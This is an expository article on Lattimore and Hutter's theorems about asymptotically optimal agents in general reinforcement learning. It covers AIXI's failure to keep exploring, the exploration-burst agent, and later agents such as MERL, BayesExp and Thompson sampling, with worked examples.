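# Lattimore and Hutter on asymptotically optimal agents in general reinforcement learning

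## The problem: learning to act well in any computable world

Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, studies agents that learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Most of its theory covers restricted worlds, such as a row of slot machines with fixed odds or a game with a limited number of positions. General reinforcement learning drops these restrictions and studies how well an agent can do when it knows almost nothing about its world in advance. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) assumed only that some computer program could calculate how the world responds, and asked whether a single agent could come to act as well, in the long run, as one that knew its world from the start.

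An asymptotically optimal agent must learn to act well in every world of the class, but there is no limit on how long it may take.

### Agent, environment and value

At each time step, the agent takes an action from a finite set, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the sequence of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that uses the history to choose the next action (a deterministic policy) or to set the probability of each action (a stochastic policy). An environment is a rule that uses the history and the latest action to determine the next observation and reward, or their probabilities. The rewards define the goal. For example, a designer who wants a chess player can give a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and the agent has to work out the rules from what happens after its moves.

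An agent that knew its environment could in principle find the best policy by looking ahead through every sequence of actions and outcomes, averaging over the outcomes and taking the best action at each branch. For chess, that calculation is too long to carry out. An agent that does not know its environment has to spend some steps finding out what its actions do (exploration), and it may earn less reward during those steps than it would by using what it already knows (exploitation). Researchers understand this conflict well for bandits, which are slot machines with unknown odds, and for finite Markov decision processes, where the next outcome depends only on a visible current state and the latest action.

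Lattimore and Hutter required only that the environment be computable, meaning that some program can calculate its responses, with no limit on time or memory. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example of how wide a range of environments this allows. In the example, the agent receives no observations. Its reward is 1 when its action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step, and 0 otherwise. A short program can run this environment, even though it can't be modeled with a finite set of states.

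Lattimore and Hutter limit the problem to computable worlds partly for philosophical reasons. According to the Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a person would intuitively call computable. A stronger form holds that the universe itself is computable, perhaps with a supply of random noise. Lattimore and Hutter argue that if this is right, computable environments are the largest class of interest. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), Hutter had arrived at much the same class by a different argument. An agent that allowed for every conceivable environment would make no progress, so one has to assume that the world has some structure, and computable structure is the only kind that a computation can uncover. The 2011 paper considers only deterministic environments for simplicity, but later work also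 allows random ones.

To compare policies one needs a score. Rewards go on for ever, so their plain sum may be infinite, and a discount function removes the difficulty by attaching a weight $\gamma_k$ to the reward at each step $k$, with a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the total weight that remains from step $t$ onwards, and $h_{<t}$ for the history before step $t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\mu$ is then

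$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h_{<t}\right],$$

the expected discounted future reward from the present history, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The best value that any policy can reach from the same history is $V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t})$.

Without the rescaling by $1/\Gamma_t$, every agent would count as optimal in the limit. With weights of $0.9^k$, for example, the total weight remaining at step 100 is about 0.00027. The unrescaled values of the best and worst policies could differ by at most that much, and the difference would keep shrinking toward zero.

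### How far ahead the agent looks

The effective horizon at time $t$ is the smallest number of steps $h$ such that the steps beyond it carry at most a small chosen share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining discount weight, that is, $\Gamma_{t+h}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. How the horizon changes over time depends on the discount function.

Geometric discounting, the usual choice, sets $\gamma_k = \gamma^k$ for some constant $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If $\gamma = 0.9$, the share of weight left after $h$ more steps is $0.9^h$. Since $0.9^{22}$ is about 0.098, the next 22 steps carry about 90% of the weight. This is true at step 1 and at step one million, so the agent never becomes more far-sighted.

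The weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$ give the agent a horizon that grows with time. Each weight equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum from step $t$ onwards and leave $\Gamma_t = 1/t$. After $h$ more steps, the share of this weight left is $t/(t+h)$. Half of it therefore lies beyond the next $t$ steps, and covering 90% takes $9t$ steps, which is 900 at step 100 and nine million at step one million. Lattimore and Hutter wanted to allow for growing horizons partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted as they get older.

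They also had a mathematical reason, because whether asymptotically optimal agents exist depends on the horizon. Suppose a world hides a large reward behind a long run of steps without reward. Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps carries about half a per cent of the remaining weight, so an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring it. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, an agent at step one million that ignores a reward hidden behind another million steps may give up half of the remaining weight. To rule out such a reward, it would have to experiment for another million steps.

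### Two standards of optimality

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the class of environments. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the best possible value and its own goes to zero in each of them:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero:

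$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left[V^{*}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})\right] = 0 \quad \text{for every } \mu \in \mathcal{M}.$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ produces in $\mu$. In random environments, the limits must hold with probability 1. Any strongly optimal policy is also weakly optimal.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference between strong and weak optimality with a two-armed bandit in which one arm gives reward 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The best policy always pulls the better arm and has value 2/3. Strong optimality requires that the probability of the agent pulling the better arm tends to 1, while weak optimality requires only that the fraction of pulls that go to the better arm tends to 1.

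An agent that has found the better arm might still go back to the worse one at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, to check it. In its first million steps it does this 20 times. With geometric discounting at 0.9, each check loses a third of a reward on a step that carries a tenth of the weight, so the agent's value dips about 0.033 below the optimal value just before every check. The dips never get smaller, so the agent is not strongly optimal. But they do get rarer, so the average gap goes to zero and the agent meets the weak standard in this bandit.

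The weak standard permits infinitely many bad mistakes, provided that the fraction of time steps on which the agent makes them tends to zero. Lattimore and Hutter concede that this definition looks more arbitrary than the strong one. They require the number of serious errors in $n$ steps to grow more slowly than $n$, but one could require it to grow more slowly than $\log n$. They chose the loosest version that still made sense to them. Both standards compare the agent with the best possible behavior from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into a trap counts as optimal once it can do no better from there.

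Self-optimising policies, which Hutter studied in 2002, meet an older standard that is easy to confuse with these two. Their value converges to the best possible value in every environment of the class. As Lattimore and Hutter define the property, the value must converge on every infinite history, including histories the policy would never have produced, which makes the standard much harder to meet. For example, suppose action A always gives a reward of 1/2 in two worlds, while action B always gives 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A history in which A was chosen every time would look the same in both worlds, so whichever action the policy takes next is wrong in one of them. Under geometric discounting at 0.9, that mistake lowers the value by at least 0.05, however long the history is. A policy that chooses its own actions can avoid this problem by trying B once early on.

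### AIXI and the end of exploration

Before 2011 the leading candidate for an agent that could learn any computable world was AIXI, which Hutter had proposed. AIXI is a Bayesian agent that starts with a prior weight on every computable environment and revises the weights by Bayes' rule as observations and rewards come in. The prior favours simple environments by giving each environment $\nu$ weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, so each extra bit halves the weight. The weighted sum of all the environments is a mixture, $\xi$, and AIXI follows the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. Catt (2022) notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no program can carry this out, because $K$ is incomputable. AIXI serves as an ideal against which to measure agents that someone could build.

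Hutter had given good reason to expect much of the Bayesian policy by proving that if any policy is self-optimising for a class of environments, then the Bayesian policy for that class is too. The argument is short for average reward over a growing lifetime. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments. Call the best possible value in an environment minus the policy's own value there its shortfall. The Bayesian policy maximises the weighted average, so its weighted sum of shortfalls is at most that of any other policy. Since no shortfall is negative, the Bayesian policy's shortfall in one environment $\nu$ is at most the other policy's weighted sum divided by the weight of $\nu$. If all the other policy's shortfalls go to zero, the Bayesian policy's shortfall in $\nu$ must too.

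The theorem covers ergodic Markov decision processes, in which every state can be reached from every other. It does not cover all computable environments, where a self-optimising policy need not exist, as the two worlds with actions A and B show. In his 2004 book, Hutter conjectured that AIXI met the less demanding weak standard in every computable environment.

Laurent Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he proved that no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior can be weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, and his proof relies mainly on the fact that AIXI eventually stops exploring. In Catt's outline of the construction, Orseau defined two environments. AIXI's action is best in the first, but a different action, the one an informed agent would take, is best in the second. Orseau returned to the negative result in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal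 agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Lattimore and Hutter called the result somewhat surprising because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploration and exploitation correctly.

Later descriptions of AIXI do not always account for this. In the abstract of their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) describe it as an agent that "learns to act optimally in unknown environments". Catt's thesis, which includes an adapted version of the book's first chapter, likewise states that AIXI will eventually act as well as the optimal agent in any environment it considers, then reports Orseau's result a page later. The general claim is false for the class of all computable environments. Hutter's theorem, which requires that a self-optimising policy exists, still holds.

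Cohen and colleagues show how a Bayesian agent stops exploring, using an example small enough to work through by hand. The agent has two levers. The steady lever always gives a reward of 1/2. The doubtful lever gives 0 before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and probability $1/(2(i+1)(i+2))$ to each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so the first three probabilities are 1/4, 1/12 and 1/24. Rewards are discounted geometrically by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the current step has a tenth of the total weight.

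If the agent never tries the doubtful lever, its value is 0.5. If it tries the lever once, at step 0, there are two possible outcomes. With probability 1/4, the lever already gives reward 1, and the agent collects that reward on every step, for a value of 1. With probability 3/4, the agent gets nothing on this step and goes back to the steady lever, for a value of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value of trying the lever is therefore 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, which is higher than the 0.5 from never trying it.

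Suppose that the agent tries the doubtful lever at step 100 and gets 0. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and Bayes' rule raises the probability of "for ever" to 102/103. Even if every remaining world gave a reward of 1 from the next test onward, that test would be worth at most (102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1, or about 0.455, which is less than the 0.5 from the steady lever. Waiting doesn't make a test more valuable, because the agent learns nothing new about the doubtful lever until it tries it again. By the same arithmetic, a test is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1 in 11 chance of success, and a single failure at step 8 or later pushes the chance below that permanently.

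If the doubtful lever starts giving reward at step 500, the agent will not find out. From then on it collects 1/2 per step, where an informed agent would collect 1. The gap stays at 1/2, so its average over time also tends to 1/2, and the agent fails both the weak and the strong standard. Its reasoning was still sound, because it gave the true world a prior probability of about two in a million, and at those odds it could expect another test to lose more reward than it gained. Cohen and colleagues regard stopping as reasonable, given what they prove about the dangers of exploring.

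An agent that tested the doubtful lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the lever gave a reward, would meet the weak standard in all of these worlds. But it would be making bets that are unfavorable by its own probabilities.

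## The 2011 theorems and the exploration they require

Orseau's result ruled out Bayesian agents with a fixed prior, but some other agent might still have been able to learn every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter therefore considered all deterministic policies. They proved a negative theorem in three parts (Theorem 8 in the full version of their paper) and a positive one (Theorem 11), both for the class of all deterministic computable environments.

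The negative theorem has three parts: (1) no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal under any computable discount function; (2) no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal; and (3) for some discount functions, no policy, computable or not, is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why the strong standard is out of reach

The proof of Part 1 uses two worlds that look the same to the agent. In the first, the agent has two actions and receives no observations. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0, so the best policy is to always play "up", which has value 1/2.

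If a policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal, its value in this world must converge to 1/2, which limits how long it can keep playing "down". A run of "down" counts as long if it covers more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. At the start of a long run, at most three quarters of that weight is left for steps that can give reward 1/2, so the policy's value is at most 3/8. If $\pi$ made infinitely many long runs, its value would be at most 3/8 infinitely often and could not converge to 1/2. There must therefore be a step $T$ from which $\pi$ never starts a long run.

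The second world is identical to the first until step $T$. After that, "up" still gives a reward of 1/2, and "down" gives 0 until the agent completes a long run. The step that completes the run gives 1, as does every later "down". Since $\pi$ never completes a long run, it receives the same rewards and takes the same actions as in the first world, and never detects the change. Its value is at most 1/2. An agent that starts playing "down" at any step after $T$ loses at most a quarter of the remaining weight before it starts earning 1, so its value is at least 3/4. The gap is at least 1/4 at every step from $T$ onwards.

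With geometric discounting at 0.9, the first two steps of a run carry 19% of the remaining weight and the first three carry 27.1%, so three steps already count as a long run. An agent that plays "down" from now on receives rewards of 0, 0 and then 1 forever, for a value of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The policy $\pi$ has a value of at most 0.5 because it never plays "down" three times in a row.

The second world belongs to the class because a short program can run it. The program needs the constant $T$ and must work out when a run is long, so the theorem assumes a computable discount function. The program never has to calculate what $\pi$ would do, so the proof also covers uncomputable policies. Lattimore and Hutter think that some uncomputable discount functions probably allow strongly optimal policies, but they expect those functions to be pathological. Leike (2016) stresses in *Nonparametric General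 Reinforcement Learning* that the negative results hold only for deterministic policies. Later researchers used randomness to get around Part 1.

Lattimore and Hutter explain that strong optimality essentially requires the agent to stop exploring, after which the world can change without the agent noticing. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent has to give up "down" altogether in the first world, because each single "down" lowers the value by 0.05 when the agent takes it. With a growing horizon, a single "down" lowers the value less and less, so the agent could go on trying it now and then, but long runs of "down" would still have to end. In either case, if the agent meets the strong standard in the first world, the gap never closes in the second, so it fails even the weak standard there.

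### Why no program can meet the weak standard

Part 2 has a much shorter proof. For any computable policy, there is an environment that runs the policy's own program on the history and gives a reward of 0 if the agent takes the action the program chooses, and 1 otherwise. At every step, the policy gets 0, while an agent that knew the environment would get 1. The average gap is therefore 1 under any discount function. Lattimore and Hutter say the argument contains no really new idea and refer to Shane Legg's 2006 work on prediction.

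The construction does not work against an uncomputable policy, because the environment would then be uncomputable too and fall outside the class. It also fails against a program with a random number generator, because the environment cannot predict the generator's output. A policy that picks one of two actions at random would collect a reward about half the time. Part 2 therefore leaves open whether a randomized program could be weakly optimal.

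### Why very far-sighted agents fail both standards

Part 3 uses the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$. At step $t$, half of the remaining discount weight lies beyond the next $t$ steps. In the first world, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 1/4. Suppose that a policy is weakly optimal, and that infinitely often it plays "down" at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. During the first half of such a run, more than a quarter of the remaining weight falls within the run, so the policy's value is more than 1/16 below the best. These steps make up a quarter of all steps up to $2t$, so the average gap is more than 1/64 at the end of every such run. This contradicts weak optimality, so the runs must stop by some step $T$.

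In the second world, from step $T$ onwards, "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 1/4 until the agent has played "down" at every step from some $t$ to $2t$. From step $2t$ on, "down" pays 1. (The printed definition swaps the two lower rewards, but the calculation in the proof uses this version.) The policy never completes such a run, so its value is at most 1/2. An agent that plays "down" from step $t$ onwards gets 1/4 on the first half of the weight and 1 on the second half:

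$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

The gap is at least 1/8 at every later step, and so the average gap cannot go to zero.

The weights $1/(k(k+1))$ differ from geometric discounting in how long a useful experiment takes. With a geometric factor of 0.9, the experiment in Part 1 takes three steps at any age, and an agent can repeat it for ever at longer and longer intervals and still meet the weak standard. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, each experiment takes up half of the agent's life so far, however rarely the agent experiments.

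Lattimore and Hutter believed that the proof would extend to other computable discount functions whose horizon grows in proportion to time, though they expected the extension to be messy. In the conference version of the paper, they add that the negative results also apply to bandits, because none of the worlds in the proofs uses observations. In these bandits, the reward from an arm depends on which arms the agent pulled before, unlike in the usual bandit problem, where the odds are fixed.

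Lattimore and Hutter call the choice of discount function a major philosophical challenge. They considered dropping discounting and allowing only worlds where the total reward can never exceed 1, an idea from earlier work by Legg and Hutter. All the negative results still hold under that change, but the positive one does not.

### An agent that explores for ever

Theorem 11 is the positive result. Under geometric discounting, there is an agent that is weakly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic computable environment, with probability 1. It works as follows, for two available actions:

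1. Put all deterministic computable environments in a list. At each step, find the first one on the list that fits everything in the history, and use it as the model.
2. Normally, take the action that is best according to the model.
3. At each step $n$, start an exploration burst with probability $1/n$. The burst lasts about $\log n$ steps, and during it the agent picks every action by tossing a fair coin.

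The agent changes its model only finitely many times. An environment that fails to fit the history can never fit again, so the agent only moves down the list, and it cannot move past the true environment, which always fits. The final model need not be the true environment, because the two might differ only in how they respond to actions the agent has not tried.

Suppose the average gap between the best policy and the one the final model recommends does not go to zero. Then, for some $\varepsilon$, the gap is at least $\varepsilon/4$ at a substantial share of steps, again and again. The agent follows the recommended policy nearly all of the time, and the model has always predicted the results correctly. The model must therefore be wrong about the best policy, and a gap this large means that the error would show within $h$ steps if the agent followed that policy. Under geometric discounting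 the horizon is constant, so $h$ does not depend on the time.

The agent does not know the better plan, but it can follow it by chance. With probability 1, infinitely many bursts start at steps where the gap is at least $\varepsilon/4$. Once bursts are longer than $h$ steps, each has the same chance, $2^{-(h+1)}$, of matching the better plan for long enough to expose the error. Because there are infinitely many such bursts, one succeeds with probability 1. The agent would then drop the model, which contradicts the assumption that it was final. So the policy that the final model recommends must be weakly optimal.

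The bursts take up too little time to affect the average in the limit. The expected number of bursts up to step $n$ is $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$, or roughly $\ln n$, and none lasts much longer than $\log n$ steps, so the total time spent exploring grows like $(\log n)^2$, a vanishing fraction of $n$. A burst also lowers the agent's value during the steps just before it, but under geometric discounting only a fixed number of those steps matter for any given tolerance. If a burst leads the agent into a trap, the trap does not count against the agent later.

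The probability of starting a burst has to fall at about the rate $1/n$. If it were $1/n^2$, the expected number of bursts over the agent's infinite life would be less than two, and exploration would end. If it were a constant 1%, bursts would eventually last longer than the average time between them, and the agent would spend most of its time acting at random.

Exploring one step at a time would not be enough either. If the agent explored each step separately with probability $1/n$, the chance of exploring at both step $n$ and step $n+1$ would be $1/(n(n+1))$. These chances add up to 1 over all $n$, so with probability 1 the agent would explore two steps in a row only finitely often. It might therefore never find a reward that appeared late and needed two unusual actions in a row. Leike states the general requirement that the agent must explore for an entire effective horizon infinitely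 often.

The bursts must also get longer because the agent has to close gaps of every size, even though the horizon for any one tolerance is fixed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first 22 steps carry 90% of the discount weight, the first 44 carry 99% and the first 66 carry 99.9%. If its bursts always lasted 22 steps, the agent could miss a reward of 1 per step that begins with the 30th correct action. That reward is worth about 0.047, and the gap would never close. Bursts of length $\log n$ eventually exceed any fixed length.

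No program can run this agent. It needs random numbers, and it needs the full list of environments, which no program can produce without also including programs that sometimes fail to respond. The agent is stochastic, but Lattimore and Hutter note that it can be made deterministic by fixing all the coin tosses in advance, using infinite sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. They expected that if the list puts simpler environments first, the agent would behave much like AIXI, except that it never stops exploring.

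### What the exploration costs

Lattimore and Hutter give no figures for the effect of exploration, but the agent's definition is enough to calculate some, taking $\log$ as the natural logarithm. In the agent's first million steps, the expected number of bursts is about 14, containing roughly 100 exploratory steps in total. Including the 22 steps before each burst, the bursts noticeably affect about 400 steps. By step one billion, the expected number of bursts is still only 21.

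Exploring this rarely sacrifices little reward, but it makes learning extremely slow. Suppose that "up" gives a reward of 0.001, and that "down" gives 0 for the first 21 plays in a row and 1 from the 22nd on. With a discount factor of 0.9, going for the larger reward is worth $0.9^{21}$, so an agent that keeps playing "up" has a gap of about 0.11 at every step. No burst is long enough to find the larger reward until about step 1.3 billion. After that, a burst has about a 1 in 4.2 million chance of starting with 22 "downs". Later bursts are longer and leave more room for such a run, but the agent still does not have an even chance of finding the reward until around step $e^{3400}$, a number with almost 1,500 digits.

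The proof has to cover harder worlds, in which one wrong action spoils the attempt and the agent gets only one try per burst. For an average gap of 0.1, the proof relies on steps where the gap is at least a quarter of that, 0.025. At those steps, the agent may need to get 37 choices right in a row. The chance of this is $2^{-37}$, or about 1 in 137 billion, so the agent needs about 95 billion bursts for an even chance of success. Since the number of bursts by step $n$ is only about $\ln n$, the median wait is around $e^{10^{11}}$ steps. The average wait is infinite, because the chance that the agent is still waiting at step $n$ shrinks too slowly as $n$ grows.

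The agent still meets the weak standard in such a world, since a finite delay has no effect in the limit. Theorem 11 proves that a balance between exploring and exploiting exists, but it guarantees nothing about the agent's behavior within any realistic time.

### Replies and open questions

Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that the negative results look like a problem for artificial general intelligence, since nobody can build an uncomputable agent. One of their several replies was that a program with access to true random noise might be weakly optimal, although they called this unlikely elsewhere in the same discussion.

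Lattimore and Hutter also replied that the real world does not generally seem to be adversarial in the way that the environment in the proof of Part 2 is. That environment is about as complex as the policy it defeats and is constructed only to defeat it. They made an exception for an environment that is itself a learning agent, because it and the agent could then race to become ever more complex. There might also be a computable, weakly optimal policy for some very large class of environments that is smaller than the class of all computable ones. Their own agent needs only a random number generator if a program can list the environments in the class, as it can for finite Markov decision processes with deterministic transitions and rational rewards.

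They also pointed out that people usually care about how an agent behaves in the near future, and the limit is mainly a mathematical convenience. This seems the most important of the replies, given the waiting times above, but it counts against their positive theorem as much as against the negative ones. They expected definitions of intelligence that cover near-term behavior to be hard to find. The remaining option was to accept that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement and look for a weaker one that is still useful.

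The paper ends with six open questions. Two are how to extend the negative theorem to more discount functions and exactly which discount functions allow a weakly optimal policy. Another is whether a program that uses random numbers can be weakly optimal under any discount function. Lattimore and Hutter also wanted to extend their agent to random environments, which they thought possible but messy, and to prove that AIXI becomes weakly optimal when given a similar exploration component. Finally, they called for other formal measures of optimality and intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that Lattimore's 2013 doctoral thesis contains results on discount functions, random environments and a version of AIXI with added exploration.

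## From Lattimore's thesis to a strongly optimal agent, 2012 to 2019

Between 2012 and 2019, Lattimore, Hutter and their colleagues answered most of the questions that the 2011 paper had left open. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, Lattimore set aside computing time and studied only how much experience an agent needs. Some of the agents he constructed provably cannot run on any computer. He proved both asymptotic results and finite bounds on how many mistakes an agent makes.

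### Bounds on the number of mistakes

Such a bound is possible when the agent can narrow down its world in advance. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, considered an agent that knows its environment is one of $N$ candidates, which may be random and may depend on the whole history. They counted the steps at which the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best possible. Their agent, MERL (Maximum Exploration Reinforcement Learning), keeps this count to $O(N \log^2 N)$ with high probability. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, a geometric discount factor $\gamma$ and a failure probability $\delta$, the full bound grows like

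$$\frac{N}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)}\,\log^2\frac{N}{\delta\varepsilon},$$

apart from smaller logarithmic factors.

MERL explores when the remaining candidates differ in a way that affects reward. At each step it considers every policy that is optimal in at least one candidate, and finds the policy and pair of candidates for which the predicted values differ most. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon/4$, MERL follows that policy for a whole horizon. At least one of the two predictions must be more than $\varepsilon/8$ from the true value, so the rewards tend to provide evidence against the candidate that made it. MERL drops a candidate once enough evidence has built up against it. When no difference exceeds $\varepsilon/4$, the best policy for any remaining candidate is nearly optimal in the true environment, and MERL follows one of these policies for a step.

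The constants in the theorem are very large. For two candidates, a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem allows about 1.6 trillion bad steps. It also does not limit how late they occur.

*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) lowered the figure in this example to about 30 million with a different agent, which judges candidates by their observations as well as their rewards. The agent also learns faster when the candidates are easy to tell apart. In one class of bandits, the bound falls by a factor of 16 when the best arm stands out four times as clearly.

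No agent can do much better in the worst case. The 2013 paper gave a class of $N$ environments in which every agent makes as many mistakes as the upper bound allows, up to logarithmic factors, and the 2014 paper closed most of the remaining gap. In the 2014 paper's construction, an action becomes worth taking at a different time in each environment. The agent has to retest the action in every period without being misled in any of them, which raises the number of mistakes from order $N$ to order $N \log N$.

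For infinite classes, the condition is compactness. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag define the distance between two environments as the largest difference between a policy's values in the two, over all policies and histories. If $N$ balls of radius $\varepsilon$ cover the class, a variant of MERL has much the same bound as it would for $N$ environments. A compact class has such a finite cover for every $\varepsilon$.

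The class of all computable environments is not compact. It includes worlds like those in the 2011 proofs, where three "downs" in a row unlock the better reward only from step 100, or only from step 200, 300 and so on. At the step where one world changes, the value of playing "down" from then on is 0.81 in that world and almost 0 in the later ones. There are infinitely many such worlds, all far apart, so no finite number of small balls covers them. Lattimore and colleagues conclude that no agent has a single finite bound on its mistakes across all computable environments, which leaves only results about the limit for that class.

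### Optimism and information gain

The agents that followed differ mainly in how they decide when to explore. In 2012, Peter Sunehag and Hutter proposed an optimistic agent, which acts as if it were in the most favorable environment that still fits its history. If the rewards are as good as expected in that environment, the agent has lost nothing, and if they are worse, it can rule that environment out. According to Lattimore and Hutter's 2014 paper, Sunehag and Hutter proved bounds on the number of mistakes for deterministic environments and asymptotic results for random ones.

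An optimistic agent needs a limited list of candidate environments. Among all computable environments, there is always one that fits the history so far and gives reward 1 at every later step whatever the agent does, so optimism alone would not help the agent choose an action. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses and plan over a much shorter horizon than their designer would like.

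Lattimore's thesis took a different approach with BayesExp, which combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only information. As Leike describes it, BayesExp calculates the largest expected information gain of any policy over the coming effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls slowly toward zero, BayesExp follows the most informative policy for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes one step of the policy that is best according to its current probabilities, then checks again.

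In the earlier example, the Bayesian agent never tries the doubtful lever again after a failed test at step 100. The chance that the lever has started giving reward approaches 1 in 103 as the agent waits, so one more test has an expected information gain of up to 0.055, using natural logarithms. BayesExp's threshold eventually falls below that figure, and it tests the lever again. With a threshold of $t^{-1/4}$, this would happen at about step 112,000. If that test failed too, the next would come around step $6 \times 10^{15}$.

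BayesExp spends a vanishing share of its time exploring if the threshold $\varepsilon_t$ falls slowly enough. Suppose the total information available is a finite amount $E$. Each exploration phase up to step $t$ gains at least $\varepsilon_t$ in expectation, so there are at most about $E/\varepsilon_t$ phases, each lasting one horizon $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$. Exploration therefore takes at most about $E \cdot H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ steps, and Lattimore's theorem requires $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/\varepsilon_t$ to grow more slowly than $t$. Under that condition, and if the horizon never shrinks, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in both random and deterministic environments.

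### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, explores without measuring information. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues studied a version that picks an environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a full effective horizon, and then picks again.

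Leike's thesis gives an informal reason why this works. If the sampled environment predicts rewards that are too high, the agent follows its best policy, receives less than predicted, and learns from the difference. An environment that predicts rewards that are too low is harder to reject, because its predictions may be exactly right while the agent follows that environment's best policy. But the probability of the true environment never dwindles to zero, so the agent keeps sampling it, or others whose best policies are equally good. The higher rewards are then evidence against the pessimistic environments. In the lever example, about one sample in 103 eventually leads to a new test, so the agent would typically try again within a few thousand steps.

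Leike and colleagues proved that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of the class. This is convergence in mean, which permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the probability of making one at step $t$ goes to zero. For random policies, it neither implies the weak standard nor follows from it. The theorem holds without any condition on the horizon, so it applies even to the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, under which no deterministic policy is weakly optimal.

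They also proved that the agent's regret over its first $m$ steps grows more slowly than $m$ if mistakes are recoverable. Regret here is the undiscounted reward the agent loses compared with the best informed policy. Mistakes are recoverable if an agent that acted as badly as possible up to step $t$ and then switched to the best policy would be almost as well off, for large $t$, as one that had acted well from the start. The discount weights must also be positive and decreasing, with a horizon that grows more slowly than $t$. Recoverability is a strict requirement under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays constant and the environment has to allow ever faster recovery. If the horizon grows, it is enough that the environment has finitely many states and the agent can always get from any state to any other.

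This exploration can lose a lot of reward in the short run. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit with one safe arm that always gives a reward slightly below 1 and $n$ other arms, of which one gives 1 and the rest give 0. Suppose that $n$ is 100 and the safe arm gives 0.99. A Bayesian agent stays with the safe arm and gets 0.01 less than the best arm would give on every step, forever. Thompson sampling tries about 50 wrong arms before it finds the best one, so its total reward exceeds the Bayesian agent's only after about 5,000 steps.

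Thompson sampling does not meet the strong standard. In a counterexample that Leike and colleagues developed with Stuart Armstrong, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step, while a side path either never leads to a larger reward or begins to do so at some unknown step. The agent must try the path infinitely often. When the path never leads to a larger reward and the discount factor is 0.9, turning back after the first step would be worth 0.45. But the agent is committed for a whole horizon, so it continues and gets a value of at most 0.405, which leaves a gap of at least 0.045 infinitely often.

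### What randomness changes

Leike and colleagues left open whether any stochastic policy could be strongly optimal. In the 2011 proof, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. A deterministic policy fails there because it must eventually stop taking long runs of "down", so it misses any better reward that later becomes available only after such a run.

A stochastic policy can avoid this. Suppose an agent plays "down" at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time, until it finds the better reward. At step one million the probability is 1%, so in the world with no better reward the agent's value is at most 0.005 below the best, and the gap shrinks toward zero. The chance of three "downs" in a row starting at step $t$ is about $1/t$. These chances add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the agent makes infinitely many runs of three. With a discount factor of 0.9,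 three "downs" unlock the better reward, so the agent finds it however late it appears. The agent therefore meets the strong standard in every world that could be used in the 2011 proof against a deterministic policy.

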